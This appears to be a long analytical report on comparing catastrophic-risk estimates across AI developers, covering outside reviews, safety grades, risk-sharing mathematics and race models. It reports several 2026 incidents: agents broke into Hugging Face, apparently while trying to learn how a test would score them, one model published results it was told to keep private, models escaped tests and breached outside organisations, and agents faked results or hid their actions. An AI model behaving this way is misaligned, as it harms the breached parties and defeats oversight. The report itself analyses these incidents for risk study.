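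### One company under more scrutiny than the rest

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the November work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but it means outsiders can't check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Mother Jones reports that critics also doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

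METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* found that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, as Anthropic had said. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

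The terms of these reviews vary a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. In the same month, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported a broader arrangement, in which six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They may publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can redact some material, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

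Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a different problem with Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator", the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the lab it assesses.

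Other developers have had less of this attention. In October 2026, METR's *Featured Research* listed four risk reviews of Anthropic alone, two of OpenAI alone, and none of Google or Meta alone. The three from October and November bring Anthropic's total to seven. An analyst who collected every published criticism would find more about Anthropic than about Google, and could easily mistake greater scrutiny for greater danger.

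This imbalance won't disappear quickly, because there are few qualified examiners. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers even though it has raised the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

### What a safety grade measures

Ratings cover more companies than METR can, but in less depth. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. The latest edition found for this report is from July 2026.

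The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the areas they knew best. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

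| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

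The "existential safety" grade covers a company's plans, research and internal controls for extreme risks from future systems. It is more relevant than the overall grade to estimating loss-of-control risk, but it barely distinguishes the companies, because six of the nine got an F.

The five companies that answered the survey are also the five with the highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a company's score, because it gives the experts more good practices to credit and because taking part is itself one of the index's indicators. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. The missing survey is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the experts also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

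The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company that discloses little from one that does little. It can't independently verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also couldn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Theft of the weights is one of the main ways a breach could happen, so the grades leave out a large part of P(B | A).

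Other indicators the experts considered, such as user privacy and watermarks on AI-generated content, have little to do with a breach. Another was whether a company had endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could disagree with that policy and still run its systems very carefully.

The grades aren't probabilities either, so the fact that Anthropic's score is about twice Meta's doesn't mean a breach at Anthropic is half as likely. The index also doesn't combine a company's safety practices with the chance that it builds a dangerous system. Suppose a developer with a C+ has an 80% chance of building one and a 5% chance of a breach if it does, while a developer with an F has a 10% chance of building one and a 25% chance of a breach if it does. The overall chance of such a breach is 4%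 for the first developer and 2.5% for the second, so the one with the better grade is more dangerous.

The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems came close to a danger threshold. An analyst who had lowered a company's breach probability because of such a pledge should raise it again.

### The incidents of 2026

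The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index in early June, before the most serious incidents became public. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that these were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both without the usual safeguards. The day before it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly.

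METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them, whereas news reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers.

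Anthropic's models also got out of test environments that should have had no internet connection and into other organisations' real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the models breached three organisations because tests had been set up wrongly, and that the earliest of these tests was in April.

CNN followed in August with *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, The Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Meta and Google used the same contractor, so the two cases may not be independent.

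All four companies therefore failed to contain at least one model during a test. This is strong evidence that breaches can begin before a model's release, when the safeguards that apply to ordinary users may be switched off. Transformer points to other dangers at that stage, such as an employee misusing an unrestricted model or a model covertly sabotaging research on its successor.

The incidents are weaker evidence about public misuse, because a company with a badly sealed test environment may have excellent filters on its public service, and the reverse is just as possible. These incidents also provide little evidence about how likely a breach is to become a catastrophe, because none came close to one.

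### Why the counts can't rank developers

The number of outside organisations in those reports is one each for OpenAI and Meta, and three each for Anthropic and Google. By that measure, OpenAI did better than Anthropic, even though hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together on a single attack. Anthropic would rank ahead of OpenAI if the measure were the number of agents, and counting incidents would give another ranking.

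A better definition wouldn't solve the problem, because a public count depends on much more than how dangerous a developer's systems are:

expected reports = number of runs × true incident rate × chance of noticing × chance of disclosing

In the table, all the figures are again invented.

| | Cedar | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs in a year | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| True incidents per million runs | 10 | 50 |
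| True incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of noticing each one | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of disclosing it if noticed | 90% | 20% |
| Expected public reports | 7.2 | 0.6 |

Cedar's public record looks twelve times worse than Birch's, but Birch's systems cause five times as many incidents per run. If Birch's incidents are independent, there is about a 55% chance that it reports none. The developer with the fewest reported incidents may have so few only because nobody, including its own staff, has examined its systems.

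Real developers differ in every row. A developer that tests its models' hacking skills every day creates more chances for something to go wrong than one that hardly tests them. A developer with stronger models also gives its agents harder work and more access. Better monitoring raises a developer's count of reported incidents, since a company can't report what it failed to notice.

The same problem affects METR's larger collection. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for instance by faking results or hiding what they had done. The incidents came from companies' public reports, private reports to METR and METR's own tests. The collection is useful for finding out what kinds of misbehaviour occur, but it's a poor basis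 for comparing companies, because a company that told METR more would appear more often.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the most serious ones. Investigators would find out which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether their training encouraged the behaviour. To calculate incident rates from these logs, an analyst would also need to know how many runs each company made and how many it monitored.

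Without those figures, a clean record means very little. If a company finds no incidents in 1,000 well-monitored runs, the true rate could still be up to about 0.3% per run at 95% confidence, by the same 3/n rule that applies to failed tests. If the company monitored only 30 of those runs, the rate could be as high as 10%.

An incident can also lead a company to become safer. Cotra notes that after the 2026 incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. If these changes work, a company's risk will fall just after its worst year, and a count of past incidents will overstate its current risk.

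### Choosing a breach probability for each developer

Most developers have no METR review and no detailed incident reports, but that is not a reason to give them a lower breach probability. An analyst can start every developer at the same figure, perhaps the average for the companies that outsiders have examined, and adjust it only for specific evidence. If that average were 15%, the estimate for a developer with well-tested monitoring might fall to 10%, while the estimate for one that had disclosed nothing would stay at 15% or higher, with a much wider range.

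It also helps to estimate each route to a breach separately. Suppose the harm is a large cyberattack and that Cedar has already built a model capable of it. The analyst puts the chance that criminals get past the model's safeguards at 6%, the chance that thieves take the weights and use them at 4%, and the chance that Cedar's own agents start an attack at 3%. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

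1 − (0.94 × 0.96 × 0.97) = 12.5%

The METR assessments and the 2026 incidents are mainly evidence about the agents. If new evidence reduced the 3% estimate for the agents to zero, the total would fall only to about 10%. We have very little public evidence about theft, and if that estimate should have been 20% instead of 4%, the total would be 27%. An analyst could easily spend most of their time on Cedar's agents because so much more public information is available about them.

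## Adding up the risk across projects

The formula that combined Cedar's three routes to a breach can also combine the risks from several projects, if the projects fail independently. Suppose five projects each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the same period (the figures in this example are invented). The chance that none does is 0.98^5, so the total risk is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%.

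Now suppose that all five projects use the same training method, and that any flaw bad enough to make one cause a catastrophe would make all of them cause one. Each project's risk is still 2%, but the total risk is now also 2%, because the five always fail together.

Real projects probably lie somewhere in between. Say there is a 10% chance that the shared technology is unsafe. If it is, each project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it isn't, none of them will. Each project's risk is 0.10 × 0.20, which is 2% again, and the total is

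0.10 × (1 − 0.80^5) = 6.7%

Every project in the table has a 2% risk, and the rows differ only in how much of that risk comes from the shared technology. In the first row, the technology is certain to be unsafe, so all the remaining uncertainty is specific to each project and the five projects' risks are independent.

| Chance that the shared technology is unsafe | Each project's risk if it is | Total risk | Fall in the total if one project is removed |
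|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 9.6% | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 4% | 9.2% | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 20% | 6.7% | 0.8 points |
| 4% | 50% | 3.9% | 0.1 points |
| 2% | 100% | 2.0% | 0 points |

An analyst with a perfect estimate for every project could therefore still be wrong about the total by almost a factor of five. Regardless of how the projects are connected, the total is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of all the risks, so here it is between 2% and 10%.

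Even a correlation of only about 0.18 between any two projects' failures, as in the 10% case, lowers the total risk by almost a third. The lower total isn't very comforting, though, because it averages a 90% chance that the technology is safe and the risk is zero with a 10% chance that the total risk is 67%. If one project failed, the estimate for each of the others should rise from 2% to 20%.

### What could make several projects fail together

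A *common cause* is a shared flaw or condition that makes several projects fail together. The leading developers train their models in broadly similar ways, and followers copy their published methods and hire their staff. If a standard training method taught models to pass safety tests without making them safe, several developers would probably have the same problem at once. Developers also rely on some of the same protections and could lose them together. The four companies that METR assessed could catch harmful plans partly because their models reasoned in ordinary language, and a new kind of model that didn't would weaken monitoring at every company that adopted it.

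Developers share suppliers too. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, so a break-in at one cloud company could expose more than one developer's weights. Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra, was the contractor in both Meta's and Google's 2026 test incidents, and one faulty set-up may have caused both.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all failed to contain at least one model in the same year, but one year's record isn't enough to distinguish a shared cause from a high rate of incidents at every company. If each company independently had a 20% chance of an incident, all four would have one only 0.16% of the time. If instead there was a 25% chance of a bad year in which each company had an 80% chance, all four would have one about 10% of the time. But if each company independently had an 80% chance, all four would have one 41% of the time. One company's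 disclosure may also have prompted the others to search their own logs.

The clearest common cause is in the last link of the chain of arrival, breach and catastrophe. Every project's breach would meet the same hospitals, the same DNA screening and the same power companies. Suppose each of the five projects has a 40% chance of building a dangerous system and letting it do harm, and containment has a 5% chance of failing. That is 2% per project as before. If containment either works against every breach or fails against every breach, the total is

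0.05 × (1 − 0.60^5) = 4.6%

and removing one project lowers it by only about 0.3 points. Actual containment won't be so all-or-nothing, because a country might handle one outbreak and be overwhelmed by a second, so the true total would lie somewhere between 4.6% and 9.6%.

Some connections between companies make them less likely to fail together. If a small failure at one company makes the others more careful, large failures are less likely to coincide than shared technology alone would suggest.

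### Dividing the total into shares

The marginal risks of the five projects add up to less than the total risk in all three cases. They sum to 9.2 points against a total of 9.6% when the projects are independent, 4.1 points against 6.7% in the intermediate case, and zero against 2.0% when the projects all fail together.

The missing part is the harm that more than one project would have caused, which philosophers call *overdetermined*. If two projects both cause a catastrophe, removing either one leaves the catastrophe in place, so it counts towards neither project's marginal risk. In the 6.7% case, exactly one project fails 4.1% of the time, and two or more fail the other 2.6%, which is not included in any project's marginal risk.

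The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation, divides the whole total:

1. List the projects in some order and add them one at a time.
2. For each project, note how much the total risk rises when it joins those already there.
3. Repeat this for every possible order and average each project's increases.

In the 6.7% case, the first project to join adds 2.0 percentage points of risk, the second 1.6, the third 1.3, the fourth 1.0 and the fifth 0.8. Each project is equally likely to have any place in the order, so its share is the average of these figures, 1.34 points, and the five shares add up to 6.7. The same method gives each project 1.92 points when the projects are independent and 0.4 when they all fail together.

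If the projects are identical, one can divide the total risk by five. The method is more useful when the projects differ. Suppose two projects, Oak and Elm, run copies of the same base model and always fail together, while a third, Ash, uses its own technology and fails independently. Each has a 2% risk of failure, so the total risk is 4.0%.

| Project | Own risk | Marginal risk | Risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
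| Oak | 2.0% | 0 points | 1.0 points |
| Elm | 2.0% | 0 points | 1.0 points |
| Ash | 2.0% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Sum | 6.0% | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |

Oak and Elm together pose as much risk as Ash, and the shares assign half of that risk to each. An analyst who used only marginal risk would wrongly conclude that both are harmless.

Computer scientists have used the Shapley value to assign blame in much the same way. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, work out how much a group is to blame for an outcome, given a probability distribution over the ways it might come about, and then use the Shapley value to divide that blame among the group's members. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the Shapley value to groups whose actions have uncertain results,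 and prove that it has some properties of fairness and consistency. Their measure is based on what the group's members have already done, so using it to estimate future risk would require predicting what they will do.

The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the projects. When five projects always fail together, each gets 0.4 points. If one developer splits its project in two without changing the danger, there are six projects with 0.33 points each, and that developer's share rises to 0.67. Counting projects with the same owner and the same technology as one would be fairer.

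The method also requires the total risk for every possible group of projects, which means 32 groups for five projects and more than a billion for thirty. A computer can avoid evaluating every group by sampling orders at random, but somebody still has to estimate how dangerous the world would be if, say, Mistral and DeepSeek were the only projects.

A division like this could matter in court. Friedman (2025) has proposed making AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damages, partly to give them a reason to monitor one another. Any such scheme needs a rule for how much each firm pays, and a rule based on marginal risk could leave much of the damages uncovered.

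### Krueger's objection to marginal risk

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, objects to judging developers by marginal risk at all. He says developers who reason this way take it as given that others are already building systems that might kill millions, and accept responsibility only for the risk they themselves add.

Part of his objection is practical. Estimates of the number of frontier developers range from three to ten, so he first reasoned that one developer's marginal risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still unacceptable. A developer can also make any increase look small by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. And if ten companies each add one percentage point in a month, the total rises by about ten points, though no single company's increase looks alarming.

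A commenter replied with a counterexample. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first system built decides what happens, and there is a 10% chance that it is safe enough to stop dangerous successors. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 99.2%, so the chance of doom is 0.992 × 0.90, or 89.3%. With two developers, it is 0.96 × 0.90, or 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds only 2.9 percentage points, while a third of the total would be almost 30.

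Both numbers are right, but they measure different things. The Shapley value gives each of the three developers exactly a third of the total because their roles are symmetric, so Krueger's first estimate is a good estimate of a developer's share of the risk but a poor estimate of its marginal risk.

Krueger accepted the correction and agreed to change his text. He now says that his first calculation overstates marginal risk because the harm is overdetermined, meaning that one project's failure adds no harm if another would cause the same harm anyway. He also acknowledges that developers who use similar technology won't fail independently. Overdetermination matters less when the risks are small. With five independent projects that each carry a 2% risk, removing one cuts the total risk by 19%, close to the 20% that simple addition would give. Correlation matters even when the risks are small,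 because removing one of several projects that always fail together leaves the total risk unchanged.

The moral part of the argument still holds despite these concessions. Krueger imagines a biology laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Its staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless, but this doesn't make their own conduct acceptable. Their conduct would still be unacceptable if the second laboratory were certain to start the same pandemic, even though the first laboratory's marginal risk would then be zero.

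*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine can truthfully argue that he would have become ill even if he had never worked there, but in some jurisdictions all five would still be liable.

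Krueger also calls the reasoning anti-cooperative, and the earlier example supports him. When five projects always fail together, stopping one changes nothing, but stopping all five removes the whole 2% risk. In the 6.7% case, stopping one project while the other four continue lowers the risk by 0.8 points. Adding up that reduction for all five projects gives 4.1 points, but an agreement to stop them all would remove the full 6.7. A company that considers only its own marginal risk will therefore undervalue such an agreement. The commenter conceded that his calculation leaves out coordination.

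Marginal risk is still the right figure for some decisions. A regulator who can close one project and expects the others to carry on exactly as before wants to know how much closing it would reduce the total risk. But the regulator can't judge from that figure whether the total is acceptable or whether the project deserves to be closed.

Another commenter thought Krueger had missed the developers' actual reasoning, which is that their work improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the acceptance of marginal risk as a standard concept in AI policy, whatever any particular person believes. Companies have written the concept into their rules.

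### Companies that measure themselves against rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a company might weaken its own protections after a rival releases an equally capable model with worse ones. This differs slightly from asking what would happen if the company didn't exist, but both assume that the harm will be possible anyway.

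OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to confirm that the risks have changed before making the adjustment, announce it publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. These conditions may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

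Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows what it calls marginal risk analysis but makes it harder to rely on. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the total. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company's regular risk reports cover both absolute and marginal risk.

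The policy's definition refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but Krueger disputes that these risks are unavoidable. If two companies each treat the other's risk as fixed, both can conclude that their own contribution is small, although together they could remove the risk entirely. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to match or exceed the precautions of competitors with similarly advanced models if all of them can make a strong safety case.

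The idea also depends on facts that companies are badly placed to check. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which weaker protections would leave the total unchanged:

- attackers know about the rival's riskier model
- they can easily switch to it
- they gain nothing by using two models together.

Suppose ten groups each have a 1% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack if a model helps them. Six know about the obscure rival's model, and the other four would only try the famous one. While the famous model stays well guarded, the total risk is 5.9%. If its developer relaxes its safeguards because the rival's model already offers the same help, the risk rises to 9.6%.

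For loss of control, matching a rival's weak protections makes even less sense. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of loss of control, a second such model could double that chance. If the two risks are independent, the total is 1.99%, almost exactly double. The total would stay at 1% if both risks came entirely from the same flaw. But escaped systems might also exchange code and strategies, which would raise each model's own risk and could push the total above 2%.

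### When the most optimistic developer decides

Some harmful steps need only one developer to take them. If four companies with equally capable models judge that publishing the weights would be reckless, but a fifth publishes its own, everyone can download the fifth company's model.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It can arise even among people who all want the best for the world. Each person honestly estimates how much good a step would do on balance, and some estimates are too high. If anyone can take the step alone, the person who overestimates its value the most decides for everyone.

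Suppose that publishing the weights would be a mistake, with a true value of −1 on some scale of benefit minus harm. Each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each publishes if its own estimate is above zero, and one developer makes that mistake 16% of the time. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one does is

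1 − 0.84^5 = 58%

and with twenty it is 97%. The most optimistic of five estimates averages about +0.16, so the group behaves as though a harmful step were mildly beneficial, even though each developer's judgement is unbiased.

If the five voted and followed the majority, the chance of publishing would fall to 3%. They could instead keep deciding independently, but each publish only when its estimate was above about 0.8. The chance that anyone made the mistake would then return to 16%, the same as with a single developer. If publishing were a good idea, with a true value of +1, at least one of the five would still publish 98% of the time.

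A developer can also learn from what others don't do. If it rates the step at +0.5 and finds that four equally well-informed developers rated it at −1.2 on average, the average of all five is about −0.9, so the developer should hold back. Sometimes it has to infer the others' estimates from the fact that none of them has published.

The curse weakens when developers share the same errors. If all five relied on the same misleading test, they would all make the same mistake 16% of the time, and adding more developers who used that test would not change the figure. But some errors are probably independent, because evaluators do disagree about the same model. OpenAI's experts and Irregular, for example, disagreed over whether GPT-6 Astra could defeat well-protected targets.

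OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, while Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay. The curse may not explain this difference, because GLM-5.3 is weaker at building attacks, and Z.ai may put a higher value on open release without having misjudged the danger. The curse explains mistakes among developers who want the same thing, but a company that profits from a release or doesn't care about the harm would be a problem even if its estimates were perfect.

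### When a safe first project protects against the rest

In the commenter's example, a safe first system stops every later dangerous one. Without that protection, each of the three developers would have an independent 72% chance of causing doom, and the total would be 97.8% instead of 89.3%. A project that carries some risk itself can therefore have negative marginal risk, meaning that it lowers the total.

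Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careful project will finish first and two careless ones will follow. The careless projects each have an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so without the careful one the total risk is 36%. If the careful project avoids causing a catastrophe itself, it has some chance of then protecting the world from the other two.

| Chance that a safe first project protects against the others | Total if its own risk is 5% | Total if its own risk is 30% |
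|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 55% |
| 50% | 22% | 43% |
| 100% | 5% | 30% |

If r is the first project's own risk, s is the chance of protection and F is the followers' combined risk, the first project lowers the total when

r + (1 − r)(1 − s)F < F

If F is 36% and r is 5%, even a 10% chance of protection is enough for the first project to lower the total risk. If the chance of protection is 50%, the project lowers the total as long as its own risk is below about 22%. With the same chance of protection, a project whose own risk is 30% raises the total from 36% to 43%. Its protection would have to be much more reliable to avoid an increase.

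The Shapley value can be negative for the same reason. When the careful project has a 5% risk and a 50% chance of protecting the world, its share is −4.8 points, and each careless project's share is about 13.5 points. The shares add up to the total risk of 22%.

For cyberattacks, protection could mean finding and repairing flaws before anyone else has a model that can exploit them, which is the purpose of Anthropic's programme to secure critical software. For biological weapons, it could mean better detection and medicine. Some people have in mind a far more forceful kind of protection, in which an extremely capable system prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. That would give the system's owner enormous power over everyone else, which could itself be a catastrophe, and the value of r would have to include that possibility.

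All of this assumes the careful project has enough time. Open-weight models have recently matched the leaders' hacking abilities within four to seven months, and repairs to hospital networks or electricity grids can take longer. Repairs can also show attackers where to look, as Firefox's published fixes did for GLM-5.3.

The careful project also has to estimate its own risk accurately. A developer that puts its risk at 5% when it is actually 30% would go ahead believing it was protecting the world. The unilateralist's curse makes this error more likely, because the developers most willing to go first will tend to be those who most overestimate their own safety. The inequality also holds F fixed, so it leaves out any effect the first project has on how fast or how carelessly the others work.

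Anthropic similarly argues for continuing to develop AI because, if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. But its policy also promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise holds until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

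A developer with a long lead can wait and build defences. But leads at the top of the ECI have typically lasted about 11 weeks, and companies keep some of their best models private, so clear evidence of a long lead will be rare. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

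## Judging how the number of projects changes the risk each one takes

A company with a close rival may cut its testing short to release first, so some of the danger a new project brings will show up in its competitors' risk estimates rather than its own. Adding up risk project by project does not account for this effect, because it assumes that each project would behave the same way whoever else was in the field. Several researchers have modelled the effect, and although their percentages should not be read as forecasts, the models help explain which way the risk moves when a project joins or leaves.

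### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Chance gives each team a skill level between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first.
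- The winner's system works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' systems do no harm.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is the *enmity* between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, μ and e both equal 1, both teams start with a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows anyone's skill, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to it, so the expected gain is 0.008. The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of 0.005.

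The cut leaves a team better off, so both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain from cutting equals the loss. At that point the chance of disaster is 50%, and neither team can do better by changing only its own safety. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*.

With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so the same cut costs 0.002. The teams go on cutting until safety is down to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, for n teams,

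safety = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a regulator closes one of the five projects. In the model, the other four raise their safety level from 0.2 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster falls to 75%. An analyst who kept their safety level at 0.2 would miss this reduction, because the winner would seem just as careless as before.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to more cases, with μ still at 1.

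| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's skill | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by skimping on safety. If everyone's skill is public, a leader with a close rival has to skimp to stay ahead.

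More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters far more than risk-taking. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only low-skilled teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be one of them.

### When every project can cause the disaster

The weakest assumption here is that developers who lose the race do no harm. Leads at the top of the ECI have been short, and developers who fall behind keep building models. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the future value of all of them. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers time to learn how to make later models less dangerous, but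 arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period, and the reduction a laboratory requires is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. For three laboratories, the discount rate contributes 0.75% and the prize 7.5%, so each requires a reduction of about 8.3% for every month of delay. If a common rule slowed all three together, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough. Nobody would lose ground to a rival, and the rule would take account of the danger to all three.

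Gan's dangerous period runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Case | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

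The figures of 18 months and 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than any one row. Gan also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many laboratories there are, so the rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from laboratories going faster. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, the total still rises with the number of laboratories in the cases Gan calculated.

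Laboratories can also offset part of the effect of a safety rule. In the baseline, they use 5% of their compute for safety. If a regulator made all three use 25%, they would put all of the remaining 75% into capability, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, they shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

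In the same model, fewer projects and less compute are not always safer. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can lower the risk, because they can use them to increase safety as well as speed. A government-backed project that puts safety first can also lower the risk by making its private rivals more cautious, even though it adds a competitor.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, especially when their technologies are similar, but can also lead them to delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience.

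### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know about each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits.

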